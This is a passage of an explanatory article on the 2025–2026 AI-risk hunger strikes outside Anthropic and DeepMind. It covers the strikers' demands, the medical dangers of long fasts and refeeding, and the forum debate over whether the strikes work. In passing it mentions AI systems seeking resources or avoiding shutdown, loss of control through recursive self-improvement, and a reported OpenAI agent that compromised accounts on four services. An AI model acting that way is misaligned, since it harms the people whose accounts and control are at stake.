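# The ethics of AI hunger strikes: the debate in the AI safety community

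## What happened in the AI hunger strikes, and where were they debated?

A hunger strike is a public refusal of food meant to press a demand or draw attention to a cause. Since September 2025, a handful of people have gone on hunger strike because they believe artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Most sat outside the offices of a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The longest fast lasted about 30 days.

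Many people share the strikers' fears but have not joined them. These sympathisers disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether to encourage strikers, help them, criticise them or plead with them to eat. They have debated this mostly on the social network X and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

Much of the argument depends on the kind of fast. In a fixed-length fast, the striker announces the end in advance, or at least says that they will stop before serious harm. An open-ended fast has no announced end and could in principle continue until death. The strikes so far include both kinds, and a couple that are hard to classify.

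### Why the strikers fear AI

The strikers worry about existential risk, which here means the risk that AI causes humanity to go extinct or permanently lose its future. Morgan (2026), who reported on San Francisco's anti-AI activists for the magazine UnHerd, sets out the usual argument. If engineers built a system much more capable than people, and its goals didn't quite match human values, it would pursue those goals at our expense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, which keeps making them even if that means eliminating humans. The machine wouldn't have to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. Guido Reichstadter, the first of the strikers, told Morgan that AI systems could become powerful enough, "even without consciousness, to control the world."

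Samuel Shadrach, who fasted in Bengaluru, also worries that a few chief executives might end up ruling everybody. He told ThePrint in *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* that whoever controlled a superintelligence (an AI better than all humans at their tasks) could run a private military and out-invent the rest of the world.

The strikers could cite a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Reichstadter relied heavily on this point. He said that Anthropic was building something that could kill him and his children, and that its own chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted this.

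By the time of the 2026 strikes, the focus had moved to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build better ones. In June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. The company also acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control. In November, shortly before selling its shares to the public, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI, as Davis reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (2026).

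### PauseAI and Stop AI

People worried about AI have mostly worked on the problem inside institutions, as safety researchers at the labs, as officials or in think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* dates the turn towards marches, hunger strikes and other public campaigning to roughly the past two years. Two protest groups come up often in the debate over the strikes, and outsiders easily confuse them.

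PauseAI's code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law, which rules out blocking doorways. Reichstadter met another activist, Sam Kirchner, through PauseAI, and they formed Stop AI because both wanted to use tactics like that. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrances to office buildings and chained doors shut. The group also professes non-violence, but it considers civil disobedience central to its work.

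The two groups also have different goals. In an interview during his strike, *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, Reichstadter said PauseAI holds that nobody should build superintelligence until it can be done safely, while Stop AI was founded on the principle that it is too dangerous ever to build. Stop AI therefore seeks a permanent international ban, which would also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

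The 2025 strikes were not a Stop AI campaign. According to Morgan, Reichstadter had left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes and was acting on his own when he fasted at Anthropic, although Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes that fast as the work of one of the group's members.

### The strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter was 45, a father of two who had run a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he had fasted for two weeks to pressure the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. On 31 August 2025 he ate a last dinner before his AI hunger strike, then set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco, with a blackboard to count the days. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes, but no calories.

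Reichstadter's start date is slightly uncertain. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) and Morgan both place him on Howard Street on 1 September, and the Standard adds that he handed in a letter for Amodei on the first day of the protest. But Zhou's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (2025) dates that letter to 2 September. Zhou also reports meeting him on the ninth day, apparently 10 September, which fits a start outside the office on 2 September. He probably stopped eating on 1 September and began protesting outside the office the next day.

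He made three demands of Anthropic:

1. Stop endangering lives by developing AI.
2. Use the company's resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations.
3. Have Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives.

Reichstadter's condition for stopping was much milder than the first two. He told the Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, and he told the reporter for Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation." So Anthropic could have ended the strike with a conversation, at least as he described it in those weeks. Without one, the fast was open-ended, since he set no end date and no health limit at which he would stop.

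It never came, and Reichstadter ended the fast after 30 days, according to both Morgan and Davis. The count is about a day longer if it starts from his last dinner instead of his first morning in the chair.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September. He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This demand was much narrower than Reichstadter's, although The Standard's reporters likened the two. Hassabis could have met it with a single statement, and DeepMind would not have had to stop unless every major competitor did too.

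Trazzi set no end date for his fast in his opening statement. He announced its end on Thursday 11 September, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. The fast lasted seven days, counting the first and last.

Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, had joined Trazzi by then. Sheremet asked Hassabis for the same public statement, and said from the outset that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. ThePrint reports that he finished on 23 September after 16 days. That implies he started on 7 or 8 September, a couple of days after Trazzi, although the Standard reports that the two men started together.

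Shadrach held the fourth fast of that month in Bengaluru and livestreamed it on YouTube. He was 24, a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, and had completed a training programme in AI safety. He said he would still consider fasting outside a lab if somebody could solve his visa and funding problems, which he estimated would cost $20,000. He wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research, and said openly that he was seeking the general public's attention.

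In *Day 1 fasting livestream in protest of superintelligent AI*, Shadrach promised to fast for at least seven days. A week later, in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he raised the minimum to eighteen. He set no maximum, and ThePrint, which covered his strike on day 13, noted that he had named no condition for ending it either. But he also wrote that he would not fast to death. He added that he might consider it if he thought superintelligence had a more than 50% chance of arriving within a year, which he did not. With only a minimum, his fast is an awkward fit for the fixed-length kind, but his promise not to die puts it closer to that kind than to Reichstadter's.

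### The strikes of autumn 2026

The activists kept protesting after 2025. Trazzi helped to organise a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, and claimed that it was the largest AI safety protest in US history. Futurism reported that Reichstadter also attended. Stop AI was shifting its attention from company executives to legislators, and Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told Gazetteer SF that she and her colleagues had begun to consider San Francisco's City Hall. Kaufmyn stood trial over the group's protests, and a court order required her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices.

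Reichstadter held his next hunger strike at City Hall in September 2026. It seems to have received little press coverage. When Davis recounted earlier fasts for Gizmodo two months later, the article skipped this one and went back to 2025.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Police arrested at least four of them for blocking the front doors. Pho identified Reichstadter as one of those arrested in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

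Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, started a hunger strike at the same address. He had already protested against Anthropic and OpenAI that year. His central demand was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", initials that a sign outside the building jokingly spelled out as "really stupid idea".

Callender published a list of eight conditions, and said that any one of them would end the strike. As TechSpot and Davis report them, they are:

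1. Anthropic puts a warning on every one of its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone". The text must explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid being shut down (researchers call this instrumental convergence). It must also say how long researchers have discussed human extinction, and point users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.
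2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the United States.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition.
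6. Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health deteriorates past thresholds that he has set for himself.

He also urged Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom and ask for a special session of the state legislature on RSI, but he did not make this a condition.

Anthropic controls only the first two items, and the second would more or less end its business, so the warning label is the one thing the company could realistically do to end the strike. If it did, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI. The last four items don't require anybody to concede anything. Callender could satisfy the fifth simply by changing his mind, an option that Reichstadter's condition, "until he meets me", did not include.

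The fast has no end date, and Callender has said that he could go 40 days or more. Ferreira, in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026), quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to. He has also promised to stop at some level of ill health. Whether he would reach that level before serious harm depends on numbers that the news reports do not give, so an outsider can't really tell whether the fast is fixed-length or open-ended.

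A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on the second day and planned to fast for a fixed four days. On Thanksgiving, 26 November, several other people sat down with Callender at a table laid with empty plates.

Press reports disagree about how long Callender had been on hunger strike. In stories published on 27 November, TechSpot and Ferreira said he was on his third day, while Davis said he was on his fifth. Callender's own numbering supports Davis. He began posting daily updates on 23 November and called Thanksgiving, 27 November, day 4, which makes it his fifth day if 23 November was day 0. The "third day" stories were therefore describing an update that was two days old. The latest report, Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), also matches his count, as it had him still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day.

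The table gives the terms of each fast except the one at City Hall.

| Striker | Where and when | Main demand | Announced end | Actual length | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco, from 1 or 2 September 2025 | Stop developing AI, work to halt the global race, explain the right to risk lives | When Amodei agrees to meet him | About 30 days | Open-ended |
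| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London, from 5 September 2025 | Hassabis says DeepMind will halt frontier models if all other major companies do | None | 7 days | Open-ended |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London, from 7 or 8 September 2025 | Same as Trazzi | One to three weeks, unless Google acts | 16 days | Fixed-length |
| Samuel Shadrach | Livestream from Bengaluru, September 2025 | US–China treaty to pause AI research | At least 7 days, later at least 18; not to the death | At least 13 days | Nearer to fixed-length |
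| Elliot Callender | Anthropic, San Francisco, from 23 November 2026 | Stop RSI | Any one of eight conditions | Day 10 on 2 December 2026 | Unclear: no end date, undisclosed health limit |
| Sky Parker | Anthropic, San Francisco, from about 24 November 2026 | Joined Callender's protest | Four days | Four days planned | Fixed-length |

According to Morgan, neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded publicly to the 2025 strikes. Anthropic also did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment on Callender's strike. Trazzi, however, claimed support from some DeepMind employees.

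### Where people argued about them

LessWrong is a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, started in 2009, as Futurism notes. Many of its regular users work on AI risk professionally, and some work at AI labs. It overlaps heavily with the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good. Many in that movement rank AI among the world's most serious problems. On both sites, readers can vote posts and comments up or down and separately mark whether they agree with a comment, so they can upvote a comment they think is wrong.

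Reichstadter's statement was on LessWrong by the third day of his strike. Remmelt reposted Trazzi's statement there on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (2025), and Shadrach posted his own announcements on the site, with a list of questions and answers. The main thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, became so heated that one commenter reported the post to the moderators and argued that the forum should not make such behaviour visible.

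The strikers sometimes answered what people wrote about them. While still fasting, Trazzi replied at length to a sceptical comment by Mikhail Samin, who respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not started. Trazzi said he was fairly confident that the DeepMind strike would do more good than harm, and offered to discuss it again later in the year. A few months later he released a 22-minute documentary about the strike. In the post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he called the film the best follow-up he could give Samin.

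## How dangerous were the fasts?

The longest AI hunger strike so far lasted about 30 days. A healthy adult who keeps drinking fluids is unlikely to die in that time but could suffer lasting damage. Some of the danger comes when the person starts eating again. Beyond about 40 days, death becomes a real possibility. Elliot Callender has talked about going that long.

The danger of a hunger strike depends largely on what the striker drinks. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a public hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, distinguishes three kinds of fast. People on a dry fast refuse water as well as food, and die of dehydration within about a week. On a total fast they drink water but don't eat, and on a partial fast they also take sugar and vitamins. Guido Reichstadter added only vitamins and electrolytes (salts that the nerves and heart need, such as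 potassium and magnesium) to his water, so his fast was much closer to total than partial.

### What happens to the body

The liver's store of sugar runs out within 24 hours, according to *Understanding Refeeding Syndrome in Critically Ill Patients*, a medical review. The brain still needs sugar, so the body breaks down muscle and makes some from the protein. After a few days fat becomes the main fuel. The liver turns fat into ketones, which the brain can use in place of most of its sugar. Metabolism also slows to between 30% and 50% of normal, according to another review, *Management of Refeeding Syndrome in Medical Inpatients*.

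A striker starts losing muscle in the first days of a fast. Burning fat slows the loss, but once the fat is gone, the body has little left to burn except muscle and organs. A thin person runs out of fat sooner, which is the main reason body weight affects how dangerous a fast is.

Some people feel surprisingly well once the body switches to burning fat. A hunger striker named Mahany told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that he woke on his sixth day "with lots of energy". Later he became drowsy and dizzy, his muscles hurt, and he was losing a pound a day. On his eighth day, Reichstadter was sitting hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. The next day he said he was "holding up okay", Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Even if he was,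 feeling fine at that stage is poor evidence about how much longer a person can safely continue.

Other hunger strikers have fared worse over the same period. Some Stanford University students on hunger strike had lost more than 10% of their body weight by day nine, organisers told The Stanford Daily (*Nine days into hunger strike, students criticize University's 'nonresponse'*, 2025). They were tired and felt dizzy when they stood up. At least one of them had already been eating less for 13 days, so the fast may not account for all of the weight loss.

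Five people who went on hunger strike in San Francisco in 2016 got some calories from coconut water and chicken broth. Mission Local reported that two of them still collapsed in the first days, and 48 Hills reported that all five had gone to hospital by day 16.

The heart can slow down after about two weeks of fasting. Low levels of salts in the blood can also disturb its rhythm, which Novara Media lists among the most common causes of death in hunger strikers. Long fasts can also cause memory loss, delusions and psychotic episodes, according to the German study, which warns that these can severely impair a striker's ability to make decisions. Long-term effects include kidney failure and post-traumatic stress disorder, but few researchers have followed strikers for long enough to show how common these are.

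### How long people survive

The best-known evidence on survival comes from the Irish republican prisoners who went on hunger strike at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland in 1981. Ten of them died after 46 to 73 days without food, according to Integritas Healthcare. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days. All ten were under 30. Two Irish strikers survived slightly longer in 1920, Terence MacSwiney for 74 days and Joseph Murphy for 76, according to the medical review *Intermittent Fasting*.

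Another 13 men joined the 1981 strike and lived, including one who had refused food for 70 days. They survived because doctors gave them emergency treatment or their families stepped in, so their cases don't show that a fast of that length is safe.

The German study puts average survival on a total fast at two to three months for a person of normal weight. The Irish deaths suggest the lower end of this range is more realistic. An average is also the wrong number to use when deciding when to stop, since one of the ten died after only six and a half weeks. HuffPost's *The Potentially Permanent And Fatal Effects Of Martin Gottesfeld's Hunger Strike* claims that a healthy striker runs little risk of death for six to eight weeks, which seems too optimistic for the same reason.

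Dr Marya, who has treated hunger strikers, gave a more cautious figure. In Novara Media's *What Happens to the Human Body on Hunger Strike?*, Marya said that strikers enter a "critical zone" for sudden death and organ failure at around day 40. Novara is a partisan outlet, and Marya was speaking about two British strikers who were then on days 61 and 68. But day 40 is only six days before the earliest of the 1981 deaths, so the warning seems reasonable.

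These figures all assume that the striker starts out healthy. California's prison service, CDCR, tells its staff to look for several signs of higher risk:

- a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) below 18.5
- visible loss of fat or muscle
- abnormal levels of potassium, phosphorus or magnesium
- another hunger strike within the past 12 months.

The last of these applied to Reichstadter when he began his City Hall fast, less than a year after the one outside Anthropic.

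Vitamins and electrolytes help, but they don't replace food. During a hunger strike in California's prisons, inmates received vitamins and about 600 calories a day of powdered sports drink. In KQED's *Prison Hunger Strikers Getting By on Gatorade, Vitamins*, a prison health official said this would sustain them for longer, but they would still become malnourished and could damage their heart, liver and muscles. Reichstadter didn't have those 600 calories.

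### The danger of eating again

Someone who resumes eating after a long fast can develop refeeding syndrome, which can be fatal. During the fast, the body's cells gradually run down their supplies of salts and vitamins. Blood tests can miss this, because levels in the blood may stay close to normal.

Food then triggers a surge of insulin, and the cells go back to burning sugar. To do that, they draw phosphate, potassium and magnesium from the blood, and blood levels can fall abruptly. This can cause heart failure, an irregular heartbeat, fluid in the lungs or confusion, according to the *Clinical practice guideline on undernutrition in chronic kidney disease*.

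Thiamine (vitamin B1) deficiency is a related problem. The body needs thiamine to process sugar but can't make it, and stores can run out in two weeks, according to *Micronutrient status in children aged 6–59 months with severe wasting*. That review concerns malnourished children, so the timing may differ somewhat in adults. A severe deficiency can cause Wernicke's encephalopathy, an acute brain disorder, or Korsakoff's syndrome, in which people lose much of their ability to form new memories.

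Eating again raises a striker's need for thiamine when their stores are lowest, so doctors often give supplements to patients at risk. However, *Thiamine Use in Hospitalized Patients* notes that nobody knows how often refeeding makes a deficiency worse. Thiamine does not prevent the shifts in blood salts, so a striker who has taken vitamins throughout the fast can still get refeeding syndrome.

The performer David Blaine is one of the few healthy people whom doctors have studied after a very long fast. He took only water for 44 days in London and lost a quarter of his body weight. *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting* reports that his blood sugar was normal when he arrived at hospital. Once he was eating again, tests found vitamin deficiencies and abnormal liver function.

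At least two of the 2025 strikers, Reichstadter and Denys Sheremet, fasted for more than two weeks, the time in which thiamine can run out. Samuel Shadrach promised to fast for at least 18 days. Reichstadter was taking vitamins, but Shadrach's list of what he was consuming included only water and electrolytes.

### Who was looking after the strikers?

California's prison rules give a rough idea of reasonable supervision. Under the regulations published by Justia, a nurse must see a striker within seven days and explain the risks of fasting and refeeding. After 14 days, health staff must see every striker at least once a week. According to KQED, staff also watch prisoners more closely once they have lost 10% of their body weight. Some of the Stanford students had lost more than that by day nine.

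The AI strikers described much looser arrangements. Michaël Trazzi, who was 29, wrote during his fast that he was monitoring his own health, and that medics at King's Cross, near DeepMind's office, were willing to come quickly in an emergency. He thought the strike was "relatively safe" at the lengths reached so far, though he was happy to be proven wrong. A few days later he fainted and stopped. Fainting within a week is not unusual, as the 2016 strike shows, and it doesn't mean that Trazzi was close to death, though he could have hit his head on the pavement.

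Reichstadter had experience from an earlier climate fast. The San Francisco Standard witnessed a video call in which he coached Sheremet on what to take. Shadrach said he had researched the physical risks and planned for emergencies, but asked people not to press him for specifics.

Callender's promise to stop at a health limit of his own is better than no limit, but if the limit relies on blood tests, the results could look fairly normal while his reserves are running out. A long fast can also impair his judgement about when to stop. The promise would protect him better if somebody else knew his limits and could hold him to them.

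Some sympathisers worried about the strikers' mental health from the start. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* wrote that Reichstadter's fast seemed closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and feared that attention would encourage others to copy it. The commenter admitted having no good way to tell the two apart.

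That admission matters because a stranger can't diagnose somebody from news reports. Believing that AI may kill everyone is also not evidence of delusion, since the heads of the companies building it have signed a statement about the same risk. Shadrach described his mental health only as "manageable". It would have been sensible for a qualified person to ask each striker how they were doing, before and during the fast, without assuming that anything was wrong.

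### Were they seriously risking their lives?

LessWrong users argued about the danger in the first days of the 2025 strikes. One commenter said the strikers did not seem to be "seriously risking their lives", since at least one was drinking fluids and taking vitamins. Another considered a death unlikely because the strikers were young men in a rich country. Mikhail Samin replied that a hunger strike will eventually kill a person even if they take vitamins, electrolytes and sugar, and said he wasn't sure what Reichstadter would do if Anthropic never gave in.

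The first group was right about fasts of two or three weeks, provided that the striker is healthy, isn't underweight and keeps drinking. Deaths at that stage are rare enough that the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991) says short refusals of food seldom raise ethical problems. Trazzi's seven-day fast and Sheremet's 16-day fast both fall within this period.

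Their reasons didn't fully support their conclusion, though. Vitamins can prevent some deficiencies but can't stop starvation. The ten men who died in the 1981 Irish hunger strike were also young. Good hospitals in a rich country only help a striker who agrees to treatment, or whose doctors are willing to treat them despite a refusal.

Neither side was completely right about Reichstadter's 30-day fast. He stopped 16 days short of the shortest fatal fast of 1981, so he probably wasn't close to starving to death. But 30 days was long enough to risk heart problems and a dangerous reaction to food, so the fast wasn't safe even though he was likely to survive. He recovered well enough to go on hunger strike again a year later, but that doesn't rule out lasting harm.

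Samin was right about the danger from about day 40 onwards, when even a young and healthy striker could die suddenly and vitamins would not make the fast safe.

The two sides disagreed more about when the strikers would stop than about medical questions. One commenter guessed that they would all stop after 10 to 20 days, which was right for Sheremet, too high for Trazzi and too low for Reichstadter.

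It was a sensible guess, since most hunger strikers stop early. *Hunger strike among detainees*, a Swiss guide for doctors, says that severe cases are rare. It also distinguishes people who fast for publicity and don't intend to harm themselves permanently from those who refuse to stop until their demands are met. But Reichstadter's fast was open-ended, and anyone who took him at his word had good reason to worry, even though he eventually stopped.

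The same uncertainty now applies to Callender. On his tenth day he and Pho were already discussing his risk of dying, though it was probably still low. If he continues, he will reach day 40 on 1 January 2027 and day 46, the day the shortest of the fatal 1981 fasts ended, on 7 January.

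## Could a hunger strike reduce the risk from AI?

Much of the ethical disagreement about the strikes comes from different views on whether they could work. People who think a fast might help prevent extinction can accept a fair amount of danger to the person fasting, while those who think it will achieve nothing see no benefit that could justify the danger.

So far the strikers have won press coverage and some friendly conversations with lab employees, but no public concessions. Hunger strikes succeed more often than most people would guess, though mostly in very different conditions.

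### Samin's case against the strikes

Mikhail Samin made the most detailed argument that the 2025 strikes would fail. He accepted that a hunger strike can be very powerful, but only under certain conditions:

- The demand is just.
- The target has the power to grant it, and will either give in or look like a villain for refusing.
- The strikers have a wise strategy.
- They have a group of supporters.
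- The public already sees the cause as legitimate, so the strike makes people more sympathetic and they put pressure on the target.

Samin shares the strikers' fears, so he accepted the first condition, but he doubted the rest. He thought an AI company wouldn't realistically give up its main business because a few outsiders had stopped eating, and that most of the public didn't yet think the situation called for anything so extreme.

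Samin also thought a hunger strike was a poor way to get the message across. He argued that people need to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, but that they learn only that "someone is really scared of AI ending the world" from a hunger strike. He expected little coverage in the United States, and thought the strikers were more likely to make their views look fringe than to bring them into the mainstream.

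Samin called the strikes "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers felt powerless and had picked something that felt as if it might help. He thought they lacked a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an action is supposed to achieve its goal. He had talked to Guido Reichstadter before the Anthropic strike and got the impression that Reichstadter was fasting mainly because it seemed the right thing to do. Michaël Trazzi replied that the criticism fitted Reichstadter better than him. Samin agreed, but later wrote that neither striker had thought carefully about his own theory of change.

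### What could a strike achieve?

Trazzi thought DeepMind might say yes because he wanted only a promise to stop if every other major company stopped too. One commenter, who was sceptical of hunger strikes, called this "a very smart move". The other companies would never agree, so DeepMind would give up almost nothing by making the promise, while campaigners for a pause would get a lot of publicity.

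Samin answered that this also made the promise nearly useless. The companies won't all stop unless the US government makes them, so he would have asked DeepMind to call for that. He granted that the statement would help make the company's position public. That seems a fair assessment, since the statement wouldn't have slowed anyone down, but people lobbying for a treaty could have quoted it.

Other defenders thought the strikes could help even if Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei didn't give in. One LessWrong commenter thought the strikers had a perfectly reasonable theory of change, which was to bring extinction risk into the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public treats as worth discussing. On this view, a strike attracts reporters, their readers learn that some people take the risk very seriously, and politicians then find it easier to talk about. Any of these steps could fail.

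A hunger strike might do more than holding a placard at the second step. It is a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not be willing to endure it. This matters if people suspect that talk of extinction is just hype.

How strongly a hunger strike should convince an onlooker that a campaigner is sincere depends on how much more likely a sincere campaigner is to go on one than an insincere campaigner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the onlooker starts with even odds that the campaigner is sincere, and thinks a sincere campaigner is 20 times as likely to go on hunger strike as an insincere one. If the campaigner then stops eating, the odds rise to 20 to 1, so the onlooker should be about 95% sure that the campaigner is sincere.

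By the same calculation, a hunger strike is much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because people also go on hunger strike over mistaken beliefs. If someone with an unfounded fear is just as likely to fast as someone with a well-founded one, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the strike should not change an onlooker's view of the danger. This is roughly Samin's objection, expressed in numbers.

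The true ratio is probably a bit higher than that when the striker knows the field. Trazzi had worked as an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as he explained in an essay that Briefly excerpted. But anyone who wants to know whether experts are worried can read the 2023 statement on extinction, which far more of them signed.

A strike outside an office also reaches the people who work there. Trazzi said that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to offer support. According to a commenter, he reported talking to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic. The commenter had expected less sympathy and came to view the strike more favourably.

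Samin doubted that any of them had changed their minds. He said some people at DeepMind already thought extinction more likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky does, and still worked there. It didn't surprise him that they would sympathize with a man on hunger strike. He could imagine the strike prompting them to raise the subject with colleagues, which would be worth something, but he wasn't convinced they would do anything differently.

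The LessWrong commenter who brought up the Overton window also argued that the first few hunger strikers might achieve an unusual amount because so few people were doing it. The commenter thought the movement needs most of its people to eat well and do research or policy work, but said that anyone who thought these particular strikers should be doing something else ought to say what it was and why they would be good at it.

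This is a decent argument for the first strike but a weaker one for each later strike, because reporters like novelty. Reichstadter's City Hall fast in September 2026 got little coverage, even though he was the best-known of the strikers. But two months later, Elliot Callender got plenty of coverage for fasting outside a company that had gone public that week or the week before, so timing and location may matter at least as much as novelty.

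Callender's demand for a warning label also partly addresses Samin's complaint about unexplained fear, since the label would have to give reasons. According to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the label would reach about 250 million people. However, Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason not to agree to it.

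### Is any attention good attention?

One commenter defended the strikes with a deliberately crude model, in which the goal is to maximise attention to AI risk without lying, breaking the law or attracting attention that is totally hostile. On that basis, the commenter thought the strikes had positive expected value, meaning that their possible benefits outweigh their possible harms when each is weighted by its probability.

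Samin thought attention was a very bad thing to maximise, because "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots" get it too. He argued that people worried about AI, unlike cranks, have sound arguments and accurate predictions, and that they should build their campaigns around these and the public support that already exists. The writer Anton Leicht has a similar worry about popular campaigning in general. Transformer quoted him as saying that it exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters".

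The European campaign against genetically modified crops gives some support to Samin here. A forum user spent 70 to 80 hours studying it for lessons for AI protesters. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. The user concluded that the hostile tone of the news coverage probably mattered more than the amount of it. But the campaign also counts against the idea that a small protest is pointless, since small groups of activists got a great deal of coverage, some by occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. The user had taken part in AI protests and acknowledged a possible bias.

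An unpopular protest can also help a cause indirectly. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain. Its members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked them for it. The group said that its direct action had failed. But in its research, Social Change Lab credits the roadblocks with making insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won real policy changes.

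Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. It can also backfire, as Rogers also said, particularly when protesters turn violent and the whole movement gets blamed. A hunger strike harms nobody except the striker, so the risk of such a backlash is probably smaller, and the bigger problem is that the striker may look like a crank.

### What research on hunger strikes shows

The best evidence on hunger strikes themselves is in *Starving for change* (2008) by Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, who collected reports of strikes between 1906 and 2004 from the New York Times, The Economist and the news archive Keesing's. The typical strike was small and brief, and they judged the tactic "relatively successful" against governments.

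Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013) reports figures from Stephen Scanlan's research that The Atlantic had published. Nearly 76% of hunger strikers got at least some of what they wanted. About three-quarters of the strikes ended voluntarily, usually because the strikers had won something. Around 6% of strikers died.

The 76% success rate is a weaker reply to Samin than it seems, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the AI strikes. International newspapers miss many hunger strikes, and the ones they miss probably fail more often. "At least some" could also include a very minor concession.

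The bigger problem is that nearly 70% of the strikes took place in prison, and the vast majority targeted governments. A prison controls almost everything about an inmate's life, so it can offer many small concessions, and it is responsible for keeping the inmate alive. Anthropic has no such responsibility for Callender and far fewer small concessions to offer him.

In her Atlantic article, Olga Khazan also wrote that hunger strikes work best when the problem has an obvious solution, other people join in, and the public sympathises with the strikers. Scanlan added that even with favourable coverage, a strike is unlikely to succeed if political leaders aren't willing to act. The Dish's *The Gitmo Hunger Strike* (2013) noted that Khazan used these points to predict that the hunger strike at Guantánamo Bay would probably fail.

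Samin had said he would bet that people who understand how movements succeed would think poorly of the AI strikes. Scanlan's conditions are close to Samin's, so Samin might well be right. Trazzi's strike did have an obvious solution, because Hassabis could have ended it with one statement, but hardly anyone joined Trazzi.

It can be hard to say whether even a famous hunger strike succeeded, because a strike can fail to win its demands and still gain supporters. The Irish prisoners ended their 1981 fast after ten deaths, without concessions from the British government. Yet recruitment to the IRA then rose and the international media became much more supportive, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013).

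The California prison strike of 2013 is an even clearer example. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* gives it 0 points out of 6 for achieving its demands, and 2 out of 10 overall. But in *Hunger Strike*, a collection of prison reporting by the news outlet The Marshall Project, the summary of a feature published more than a decade later credits the strike with a "dramatic decline" in solitary confinement. So it may be too early to judge the AI strikes after one year. On the other hand, the prisoners began with large numbers and the Irish strikers belonged to an established political movement, so the few people on the AI strikes can't count on the same delayed success.

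### Does the evidence on protests carry over?

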